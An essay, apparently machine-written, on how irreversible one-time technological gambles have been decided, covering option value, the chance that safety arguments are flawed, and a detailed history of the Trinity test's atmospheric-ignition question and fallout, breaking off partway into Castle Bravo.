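# How societies have decided irreversible one-time technological gambles

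## What makes a technological decision irreversible, and how a procedure can be judged

An irreversible decision is one whose worst result nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or harm. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists had to work out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Other physicists later had to ask whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Biologists have engineered genes to spread through wild mosquito populations, and somebody must decide whether to release them. Climate researchers want to test ways of reflecting sunlight back into space, and companies are building AI systems that some leading scientists in the field fear nobody could control. In each case, people have to choose before they can know the outcome.

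Most technology became safe through failure. When a boiler burst, engineers found out why and gave the next one a better valve. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) gives cockpit checklists and hospital triage as examples of procedures that institutions developed from long experience with familiar risks. Institutions have no such experience with novel risks. Where the first error could end humanity's prospects, waiting to see what happens cannot work because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", as the philosopher Bostrom writes in *Existential Risks*.

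Price proposes instead that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way, admitting many people who are not having a heart attack so that they turn away very few who are. The rule determines which dangers should be examined, but not who should examine them or what should count as passing the examination.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

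The plainest kind of irreversibility is physical. Once an organism is breeding in the wild, its makers may be unable to recall it. Physical irreversibility is also a matter of degree. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that people who clear an old forest may still grow a new one that looks much the same, though its ecology will differ. So it helps to ask how much repair would cost and how long it would take, as well as whether it is conceivable.

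A step can also be easy to reverse physically but hard to reverse politically. This is usually called lock-in, which PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, describes as a society finding a technology too costly to abandon even though alternatives may be better. Much of the worry concerns solar geoengineering, which means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. The political theorist McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, argues that research alone could start the process and so recklessly endanger people not yet born. Cairns (2014), in *Climate geoengineering*, connects the fear to older work on path dependence, the way early choices narrow later ones. A small trial might have no lasting physical effect but still leave behind budgets, careers and a public used to the idea. This is a prediction, and many obstacles stand between a trial and full use. McKinnon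 also thinks that well-aimed governance could slow or stop lock-in, which would mean that how a society decides partly determines how irreversible the step becomes.

A decision is one-time as well as irreversible when its worst result would leave no chance to learn and try again. If one country released a mosquito that did lasting harm, other countries could see the result and refuse to do the same, but nobody would be left to learn from a collider that destroyed the Earth. Bostrom's later essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* has a category for the purest case, in which discovering a technology with a hidden risk accidentally devastates civilisation.

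The standard engineering approach is staged testing, which moves from the laboratory to a small trial and then to full use, with a decision at each step. It works to the extent that the small trial resembles full use. Future Earth's *Assessing geoengineering* says that geoengineering trials below planetary scale give only hints of what full use would do, and that a full test would be the same as deployment because there is no spare planet to test on.

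### What waiting is worth

There is an obvious case for delaying a decision that cannot be reversed, and economists formalized it in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, wrote about the loss of natural environments, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, wrote about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Analysts at the time commonly replaced an uncertain future benefit with its average and treated that average as certain. Henry proved that this leads to irreversible choices too often, even for someone who is not averse to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, acknowledges having done this himself.

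The OECD explains the point with a two-period example in which a forest's owner can either keep it or permanently clear it for farming. In illustrative round numbers, farmland earns 60 in each period, while the standing forest is worth 20 in the first. In the second period, the forest is equally likely to be worth 180, because it turns out to hold valuable genetic material, or nothing. The owner learns which at the start of that period.

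- Clear now: 60 + 60 = 120.
- Keep the forest for good: 20 + half of 180 = 110.
- Keep it for one period, then decide: 20 + half of 180 + half of 60 = 140.

Waiting (the third line) is worth more than either immediate commitment (the first two lines) because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and farm the land if it does not. The difference of 20 between waiting and the better immediate commitment is the option value of waiting, which economists also call quasi-option value. A conventional analysis leaves this value out because it compares only the first two lines, and it therefore favors clearing the forest.

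Waiting also means giving up benefits. In the example, the owner gives up 40 in the first period, the difference between farm and forest. If the farm had earned 100 in that period, clearing at once would have brought in 160 and delay would have been a mistake. Sometimes the harm from delay is itself irreversible. The OECD points out that a government that postpones emissions controls until the science improves allows more warming in the meantime. Similarly, more people die of malaria when a health ministry postpones a new way to fight it.

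The other condition is that somebody must learn something useful during the wait. If the owner knows no more in the second period than in the first, the best plan after waiting is to keep the forest, which is worth 110, less than clearing it at once. The value of a moratorium, an agreed halt until stated conditions are met, therefore depends largely on the work people do during it. For some experiments, waiting may not produce the knowledge needed. The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes a catch-22 in which a proper safety assessment needs the facts that the experiment is meant to discover. Delay then helps only if there is another way to learn those facts, such as through theory or by observing the same process in nature.

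The economic result holds for all-or-nothing choices. Economists have argued over whether it also holds when the decision-maker can choose how much to build. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) concludes that it mostly does and that the real exceptions are rather special. However, in a study of Costa Rican forests summarised by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that option value affected the answer much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Using the method also requires some idea of the odds, and people disagree about the odds of the gravest technological risks.

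### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A safety review usually ends in a very small number or in the word "impossible". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why a reader should take neither at face value. The number is the chance of disaster if the reasoning behind it is right. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

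P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X given that A is true, and it is the only one of these quantities that a safety report provides. The report cannot fully provide the others, because no argument can account for every way it might be wrong.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in 10,000 arguments that look as good as this one has a serious flaw, and that if this one is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in 10,000 times one in 1,000, or one in 10 million, to the risk. The total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure, and it would be nearly the same if the report had claimed one in a trillion. Past a certain point, lowering the stated figure barely changes the total, and only a more trustworthy argument can lower the real risk estimate.

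One in 10,000 seems low as an estimate of argument error, the chance that a safety argument is itself wrong. Ord and colleagues cite research on retractions in medical journals, where the raw rate was about six in 100,000 papers. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong in 1 to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the calculation. These figures don't measure errors in physics safety reports, and Ord and colleagues grant that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. Still, it would be hard to justify assuming a rate far below one in 10,000 for a long, novel argument that few people have checked.

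The flaw may be in the theory, the model or the calculation, and different checks catch different flaws. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its heat. Nobody then knew of radioactivity, which supplies more heat, and redoing his calculation would not have revealed it. In a model error, the physics is right but the modellers have left out some part of the system that matters. An error in calculation is easier to find by checking the work again. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric, a mistake a second reviewer could have caught.

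The least certain number in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. A bad argument for safety does not make a machine dangerous, and nobody has a good way to estimate this probability. One objection is that the extra uncertainty could lower the estimate of risk as easily as raise it. That is true for ordinary risks, but when the stated probability is already close to zero, it has little room to fall, so almost any correction raises it. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. That seems right, but it means that using the formula still requires somebody with expertise to judge first which mechanisms are plausible.

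Good checking can make the report's figure of one in a billion believable again. If a second safety argument is as good as the first and fully independent of it, the chance that both are flawed falls to one in 100 million, and the error term falls to one in 100 billion. But full independence is hard to achieve, because two arguments that rest on the same theory, or come from people with the same training, can fail together.

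### Why survival proves little

Humanity's survival of past technological gambles does not by itself show that they were safe, because of a selection effect in which only survivors can look back at the record. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that four billion years of life on Earth likewise does not by itself show that planet-sterilising events are rare, since observers always find themselves on a planet that escaped. They reasoned that if such events were frequent, most civilisations would have appeared earlier in cosmic history than ours did. Using the ages of planets, they estimated that such events happen at most about once per billion years. This limit does not in general cover dangers that people create with new technology.

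Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this worry is mistaken because people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and long survival is evidence of low risk even if they could not have observed anything else. The two views lead to very different risk estimates after billions of years of survival, but to nearly the same estimate after a single experiment. Suppose an experiment is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% chance of killing everyone. If everyone survives, the probability that it was the dangerous kind falls only from 50% to about 47%, even if survival counts in full as evidence, as Thomas holds. For smaller risks, the change is negligible.

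People still judge decisions by their results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with their outcomes, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. Although the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had, they rated the thinking more highly when the outcome was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a repeat with 692.

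A fair judgement must be based on what people knew at the time. Physicists now know that the first atomic test could not have set the atmosphere on fire, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk because the people who had to decide were not yet sure. By that standard, a decision can be reckless even if it ends well. We can still examine the procedure, meaning what the people in charge did about their own uncertainty.

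### Three questions for every case

1. Did the procedure find a real error, and who found it?
2. Did affected people have information, a say and a mandate-holder to appeal to?
3. Did the reviewers have independence, their own evidence and the power to stop the project?

The formula is the reason to consider errors first. If most of the danger lies in the chance that an argument is flawed, a review is useful to the extent that it finds flaws. Flaws that are found leave traces, such as a figure that changed between drafts, a withdrawn argument, a new safeguard or a postponed date. If the builders, the people who make the technology and want to proceed, catch their own mistake, they deserve credit, but this is little evidence of how well the review worked. If an outsider finds the mistake after the machine is running, the review has failed. A record with no errors is ambiguous, since there may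 have been none to find or nobody may have looked. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" assesses it. Records usually show whether anyone did either.

The second question is whether a decision is legitimate, meaning that affected people have reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. Affected people are those who would bear the harm, whether or not anyone asked them. A closed panel of excellent physicists might find every mistake and still give them no reason to accept the result except trust in strangers. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, argues that communities around the world deserve inclusive and accountable oversight of such research. Information means that people could read the safety case before the decision, in a language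 they know. A say means that somebody recorded and answered their objections, and that an objection could change the plan. A mandate-holder is a body with authority to act on their behalf, such as an elected government or a court. When the harm could cross borders, this last requirement is the hardest of the three to meet, because no such body answers to everyone at risk and people not yet born cannot appeal to anybody.

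Independent review means a check by people who neither work for the builders nor gain if the project proceeds. Johnson explains that it is scarce at the frontier of science because often the only people able to judge an experiment are involved in it, directly or through colleagues. Signs of whether reviewers were independent include who appointed them, who paid them and where they worked next. Reviewers have their own evidence if they ran a calculation or took a measurement themselves. Those who only read the builders' report and found it convincing have shown deference, accepting the builders' judgement without really testing it.

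Evidence is not enough either if the people who have it lack the power to act on it, as Price's account of the space shuttle *Challenger* illustrates. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while the agency's own engineers put it nearer one in 100. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the firm that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned that the cold could make those seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. A NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The seals failed and seven people died. The engineers had found the problem and had data to show it, but they could not stop the launch. One test of any review is therefore whether a refusal would have been binding and early enough to matter. A committee that can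 only advise, and that reports after the money is spent and the date is set, has very little power to stop a project.

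## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. The bomb worked by fission, in which heavy nuclei split and release energy. Three years earlier, some of the physicists who would design it had asked whether its heat could also cause fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, in the nitrogen of the surrounding air. If the fusing nitrogen heated the next layer of air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

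### Teller's question

In July 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met with a small group of theorists he had gathered at the University of California, Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. They were considering whether a fission bomb could ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and so cause a far larger explosion. Teller asked whether the nitrogen in the air might also ignite.

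Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, which the journalist Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. Both carry a positive charge, so they repel each other strongly, and he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned.

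*Manhattan Project astrophysics*, by the nuclear astrophysicists Wiescher and Langanke (2024), dates Oppenheimer's train journey to the summer of 1942. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, by the science writer Philip Ball in Nautilus, puts it a year later, which doesn't fit Bethe's account. Compton drove Oppenheimer to a holiday house on a lake in Michigan, where they could talk in private. Compton recalled in a memoir that they agreed that more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. Nobody did those experiments before the test, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that in 1945 there were still no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

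The checking at Berkeley found a real error. Bethe said in 1982 that Teller's calculation contained unjustified assumptions and that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". But the error was in the argument for danger, and it took a sceptic to find it. An argument for safety needs an equally motivated critic, and there is no sign that anyone at Los Alamos had that job. Teller instead gave the problem to Konopinski, whose more detailed calculations Bethe considered much better than his own. Teller and Konopinski apparently wrote a report in 1943, but only references to it have surfaced.

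### The calculation in LA-602

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), by Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin, is the written argument that survives. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so it is only indirect evidence of what the physicists relied on in July 1945, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

They first looked for the reaction most likely to ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei break apart more easily than oxygen nuclei. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most energetic reaction produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 MeV. An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy used for single particles. In the report's calculation, they assumed that every reaction would release this full amount, although many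 would release less.

They next needed the cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen nuclei, so they used the nuclei's physical size, about two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which assumes that two nuclei react every time they touch. One version of the calculation also left out the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart. Their stated policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. They also checked whether hydrogen could add to the reaction, since a bomb over the sea might raise clouds of steam, and whether the particles from one fusion could set off others. They found that neither would add significantly to the two barns they had already assumed. Measured values for neutrons striking nitrogen peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

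Against this gain in energy they set the loss. The new alpha particles share their energy mostly with other nuclei, which gradually pass it on to electrons. A fast electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off X-rays, and because air is transparent to them, that energy escapes from the hot region. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it radiates it away. Konopinski and his colleagues expressed the margin as a ratio:

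safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

The fire goes out if the ratio is above 1. They found that the ratio stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter and was only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. (Physicists often give very high temperatures in units of energy, and 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees.) They called this disquieting, with reason. The margin at that temperature would disappear if nitrogen nuclei reacted 60% more readily than the report assumed, so on its own it would be weak protection against igniting the atmosphere.

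Besides that margin, the argument relied on the difficulty of heating enough air to such a temperature. The alpha particles would fly out of a small pocket of air and deposit their energy elsewhere, so the report put the minimum at a sphere of about 57 metres in radius, roughly the distance an alpha particle travels before it gives up its energy. Heating all of the roughly 4 × 10³¹ nuclei in such a sphere to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, and more in practice, because only a small part of a bomb's energy would heat the air in this way. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium and released roughly a millionth of the energy required.

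The three men thought a fusion bomb of the kind Teller wanted to build would be more dangerous than a fission bomb because it would lose less of its energy as radiation. But it would still need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to ignite the air. Even then, they estimated, the reaction would stop after a distance much shorter than the depth of the atmosphere because of an effect called Compton scattering. In a large enough mass of hot air, X-rays on their way out would collide with fast electrons and take energy from them, cooling the electrons further.

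The three physicists concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread. But they left open a distant chance that air could burn in some less simple way, and they warned that even a reaction confined to a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic shock and contamination worldwide. Because their argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations", they considered further work highly desirable.

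The weakest number in LA-602's argument is the cross section, which had not been measured. But an error there could have mattered only with a bomb about a million times as powerful as the one on the tower, and the energy needed to heat a given mass of air was not in doubt. The case for Trinity's safety was therefore much stronger than the figure of 1.6 suggests. The remaining danger was that the calculation had left something out, such as an unknown way for air to burn. Pessimistic values for the listed quantities could not guard against such an omission, and a single set of authors, working from one theory, had drawn up the list.

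### How sure the physicists were in 1945

Bethe always said the matter was closed before the test. In the interview with Horgan he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said his only worry that morning was that the initiator, which he had helped design, might fail and leave the bomb a dud. His recorded statements from 1945 and 1946 are less absolute. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In a public article in March 1946, he called concern about chain reactions in air and water "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946).

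In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi, another of the project's leading physicists, that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a fusion bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists' conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the fusion bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make the earlier test look riskier. Still, it is striking that he would say this to Fermi, who had been at Trinity.

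David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in a 1947 technical history quoted by Ball that "science and common sense" had assured that ignition was impossible. But decades later he told Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, that the theorists had never confirmed this by calculation before the first detonations. Ellsberg also wrote that Fermi had not accepted Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible, whereas Bethe told Horgan that Fermi never believed in the danger.

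Part of this disagreement is about the word "impossible". Bethe meant that the known physics ruled ignition out by an enormous margin, while Wiescher and Langanke mean that nobody could exclude it in principle without measurements. Both claims were true. The decision should be judged by whether anyone asked how reliable the known physics was. LA-602 raises this question in its closing lines, but they were written a year after the test.

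### Compton's three in a million

The technical record gives no probability for the catastrophe, but a much-repeated story does. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth at more than "approximately three in one million", but that the result was "slightly less" and the project continued. She did not say who had calculated this or how.

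Some of the article is better supported. Compton did hear about the danger from Oppenheimer, and he wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Ball found that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. The memoir passage is good evidence that Compton thought the possible outcome was worse than losing the war, but it doesn't support the threshold of three in a million, for which the source is Buck.

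Bethe rejected the figure, saying that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any such probability. He told Horgan that Compton had never stopped worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Both accounts could be true. If the second is, Compton, the superior whom Oppenheimer consulted about the risk of igniting the atmosphere, never received the detailed answer.

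There is also a technical reason for doubt. A calculation like the one in LA-602 compares energy gained with energy lost and produces a ratio. To turn that into a probability, somebody would have had to estimate how likely each possible value of the cross section was and how likely the theory was to be wrong. The surviving record contains no such estimate from the war years. Somebody may have made an informal guess that Compton remembered, but this would be a statement of confidence, not the result of a calculation.

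The story has changed in the retelling. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's figure, and repeats this in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. He also has Compton approving the Trinity test, whereas Buck wrote about the earlier decision to continue the project. People who now cite Compton's threshold in debates about AI are using a number that one journalist reported 17 years after the event and that the head of the project's theoretical division denied.

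### Who knew, and who could have objected

By the day of the test, the idea had become a joke among those who knew of it. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The Los Alamos historian Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, notes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the talk had calmed people's nerves.

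James Conant, a chemist and senior government science official, watched from the base camp about ten miles away. He had expected a quick flash, but the light lasted for seconds. His first thought was that something had gone wrong and that the burning of the atmosphere, which people had joked about minutes earlier, "had actually occurred". His reaction suggests that at least one senior official had heard the reassurance without absorbing it, as someone might who had taken an expert's word without following the argument.

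Almost nobody outside this circle knew about the concern. Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with the civilian authorities, let alone with the other countries that shared the risk. German leaders did hear of a similar fear. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and got no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect, but Germany gave up on the bomb mainly for practical reasons.

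The philosopher Toby Ord credits the Berkeley group with taking the danger seriously, since other teams might have dismissed it. But in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) notes that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review than this calculation did. Wartime secrecy prevented such review, and scientists who believed their country badly needed the bomb were under pressure to find it safe. He suggests that the project could have appointed a red team to make the best case against going ahead and had a second group work on the problem independently. Both were feasible in secret, because Los Alamos had plenty of able physicists. Ord doubts that the group's calculations deserved much more than 99% confidence, because the same laboratory later made a serious error about the yield of a fusion bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo test. That error is a fair reason for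 caution about the people and their methods, but it is weaker evidence about Trinity itself, where the calculation could have been wrong by a factor of a thousand and still given the right answer.

An outsider did raise the issue of consent in early 1946, when the navy was planning to explode an atomic bomb under water. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that it might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, but he objected to the form of the argument. He wrote that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough to envisage what might ..." in wholly new territory, and that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

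Bridgman feared that the public would one day learn how thin the evidence had been and turn against science altogether, even if the scientists' answer was correct. He did not really expect the world to end. Norris Bradbury, then head of Los Alamos, had the letter forwarded to Groves in March 1946, but there is no sign that it altered the tests. The letter may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their argument that August, but the test series had already begun, and their report remained classified until the 1970s, so neither Bridgman nor the public could read it.

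### The later checks

The experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted took place in the early 1950s. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that, for security reasons, the experimenters were not told directly why anyone wanted the data. The measured fusion probability was smaller than the one in LA-602, which confirmed that the report's estimate had been pessimistic. Bomb-makers also learned how hard it is to ignite deuterium, which fuses far more easily than nitrogen. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they had thought igniting deuterium might be very easy.

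The public argument began in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated Buck's figure of three in a million in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that a bomb could burn the air and the oceans. Bethe answered in the same journal: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The Department of Energy asked Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, to reassess the risk. In a classified letter, he scorned much of Dudley's physics and also called ignition "completely impossible".

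Dudley was wrong about the danger, but his request that somebody redo the old calculations with modern computers was reasonable. His article seems to have led to the best analysis of the problem, which Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore published openly in *Physical Review A* in 1979. They worked out the conditions necessary for a nuclear detonation to spread through a planet's air or sea, both where the burning matter is about as hot as the radiation around it and where it is much hotter. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances.

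They also found that an explosion of 20 million megatons could ignite the ocean if one in every 300 hydrogen atoms in seawater were deuterium. The actual proportion is about one in 6,000, and the explosion would have about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet test of 1961. This result is more useful than simply calling ignition impossible, because a critic can see which assumption would have to fail, and by how much. The work still came from a weapons laboratory, and Wood was a protégé of Teller's, but outsiders could at last read and test the argument, 34 years after the decision that depended on it.

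Wiescher and Langanke re-examined LA-602 in 2024 and agreed with its conclusion. Trinity heated the surrounding air only to a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei move much too slowly to overcome their repulsion. They also noticed a reaction that the report had missed. A nuclear explosion releases huge numbers of neutrons, which can strike nitrogen nuclei and produce carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon. "They overlooked the neutron release of the bomb," Wiescher said in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024). By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

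Some of the best nuclear physicists then alive wrote the 1946 report on nitrogen in the air near a nuclear explosion, but their list of reactions left out one that really happened. The omission made no difference to whether the air would burn, but it shows how a careful study of one disaster can miss another effect in the same material.

### Fallout, the danger that was real

While the theorists regarded ignition as settled, a different group at Los Alamos was preparing for fallout, the radioactive debris that falls back to the ground after an explosion. Fallout would harm particular people, the ranchers and townspeople of New Mexico. The planners could measure it and adjust, at least in principle, and they tried a form of staged testing. On 7 May 1945 they blew up about 100 tons of ordinary explosive threaded with radioactive material from a reactor, to see where the material would go. Louis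 Hempelmann, the doctor responsible for radiation safety, estimated that 98% of the material rose into the sky, much more than anyone had predicted.

The rehearsal seems to have reassured them. About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that even on "the most extreme assumptions" no community would receive a serious dose, and that he thought nobody outside the controlled area would be measurably exposed. The army still assembled 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles for a possible evacuation, with room for 450 people at the base camp, but it did not plan to tell those people the truth. Carr describes two press releases written in advance. One blamed an exploding ammunition dump, and the other, for use in an evacuation, added that the dump had contained gas shells.

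Groves had ordered the test for 16 July because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, in Germany, and wanted to know beforehand whether he had a working bomb. The planners had chosen the desert site partly because it rarely rained there. Rain could wash concentrated debris down onto a small area, and it rained on the night of the 15th. Firing at 4:00 a.m. as planned could have contaminated the surrounding country heavily, but waiting for another day would have left Truman without an answer. They waited 90 minutes, until the weather forecaster, Jack Hubbard, called conditions "possible but not ideal".

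The delay shows that the leaders gave some weight to safety. In Carr's account, they gave up secrecy by delaying, since more people would be awake to see the flash. But they kept the date, even though the wind had been unpredictable for days. If they had been free to choose the day, they could have waited for a better morning.

The arrangements for saying no were weak too. Frank Oppenheimer, the director's brother, chaired the test's safety committee. Only the physicist Joseph Hoffman could order an evacuation, and only after the explosion. Shortly before the test, the project's doctors had set his limits at 75 roentgens (R, the unit of radiation exposure then in use) over two weeks and a peak reading of 15 R an hour. Carr notes that a US Department of Energy worker today may receive about 5 R in a year.

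Three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 20 R an hour in a canyon about 20 miles to the north-east. Hoffman recorded 15 near the hamlet of Bingham. These readings were at or above the limit, but the monitors did not evacuate anyone because they believed nobody lived where the levels were high. In fact, a couple named Ratliff and their young grandson lived on a ranch about a mile from the canyon. Officials had tried to map every household in the area but had missed this one.

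Hempelmann and another doctor found the Ratliff family the next day and decided not to move them for the time being. It had rained again that evening, and the doctors noted that fallout had probably got into the family's drinking water. Hempelmann later estimated their dose at 49.4 R over six weeks, which was under the limit but many times what Oppenheimer had predicted for anyone outside the site. The Ratliffs' dogs developed sores, and the government eventually bought 75 damaged cattle from nearby ranches.

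Few of the affected people could object, because they did not know there was anything to object to. Calloway's *5:30 A.M. July 16, 1945* tells of a rancher named Wrye who was having breakfast when soldiers appeared near his stock tank with a black box. When he asked what they were doing, they mentioned radioactivity. He did not know the word and told them that the radio wasn't on. The project did prepare for lawsuits. At the request of its claims officer, Hempelmann told the monitors to keep signed, handwritten notes in case they had to testify.

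Within a month, the laboratory made two confident predictions about safety. Its prediction about the atmosphere was right by an enormous margin, but its prediction about people living nearby was wrong, even though the project had rehearsed for it, assigned doctors to the work and needed no new physics. The causes were ordinary problems such as rain, trouble with radio contact between the monitoring teams and a house missing from a map. Decades later, Hempelmann said, "We were just damn lucky." Carr still considers it impressive that the test went as safely as it did, given how little anyone knew about radiation.

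It is still hard to confirm that the test's outcome was lucky. In 2020 the US National Cancer Institute published a set of studies that reconstructed the radiation doses people had received across New Mexico. The uncertainties were so large that its researchers could not firmly estimate how many cancers the test had caused.

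## Castle Bravo and Starfish Prime, two nuclear tests that were misjudged

After Trinity, American weapons scientists badly misjudged the effects of two nuclear tests. On 1 March 1954, Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, exploded with at least twice the expected power and dropped fallout on islanders and fishermen. On 9 July 1962, Starfish Prime, a test 400 kilometres above the Pacific, left a belt of radiation around the Earth that disabled satellites. Nine months later, President Kennedy signed a rule requiring his approval for experiments of this kind.

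### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

Castle Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. It yielded 15 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The forecast had been 5 to 6 megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, at most 6 according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), and 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

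The usual explanation is that the designers misunderstood their fuel. Lithium has two stable forms. A neutron that hits the lighter one, lithium-6, can produce tritium, a form of hydrogen even heavier than deuterium, and the two fuse readily. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. In the usual account, the designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as dead weight. But a fast enough neutron can break up lithium-7 as well:

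lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

The tritium is extra fuel, and the slower neutron can make more of it from lithium-6. Neutrons below about 3 MeV cannot cause the lithium-7 reaction. Fusing deuterium with tritium releases 14 MeV neutrons, and at that energy lithium-7 is about ten times as likely as lithium-6 to produce tritium.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, trace what physicists knew and when. Sources of 14 MeV neutrons were scarce, and few people were interested in how lithium behaved at that energy until 1953. The first reported observation of the lithium-7 reaction appeared in a journal on the day of the test. It gave a cross section of 50 millibarns for one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had used mostly existing measurements to estimate 325 millibarns for the whole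 reaction, close to the modern value of 302.

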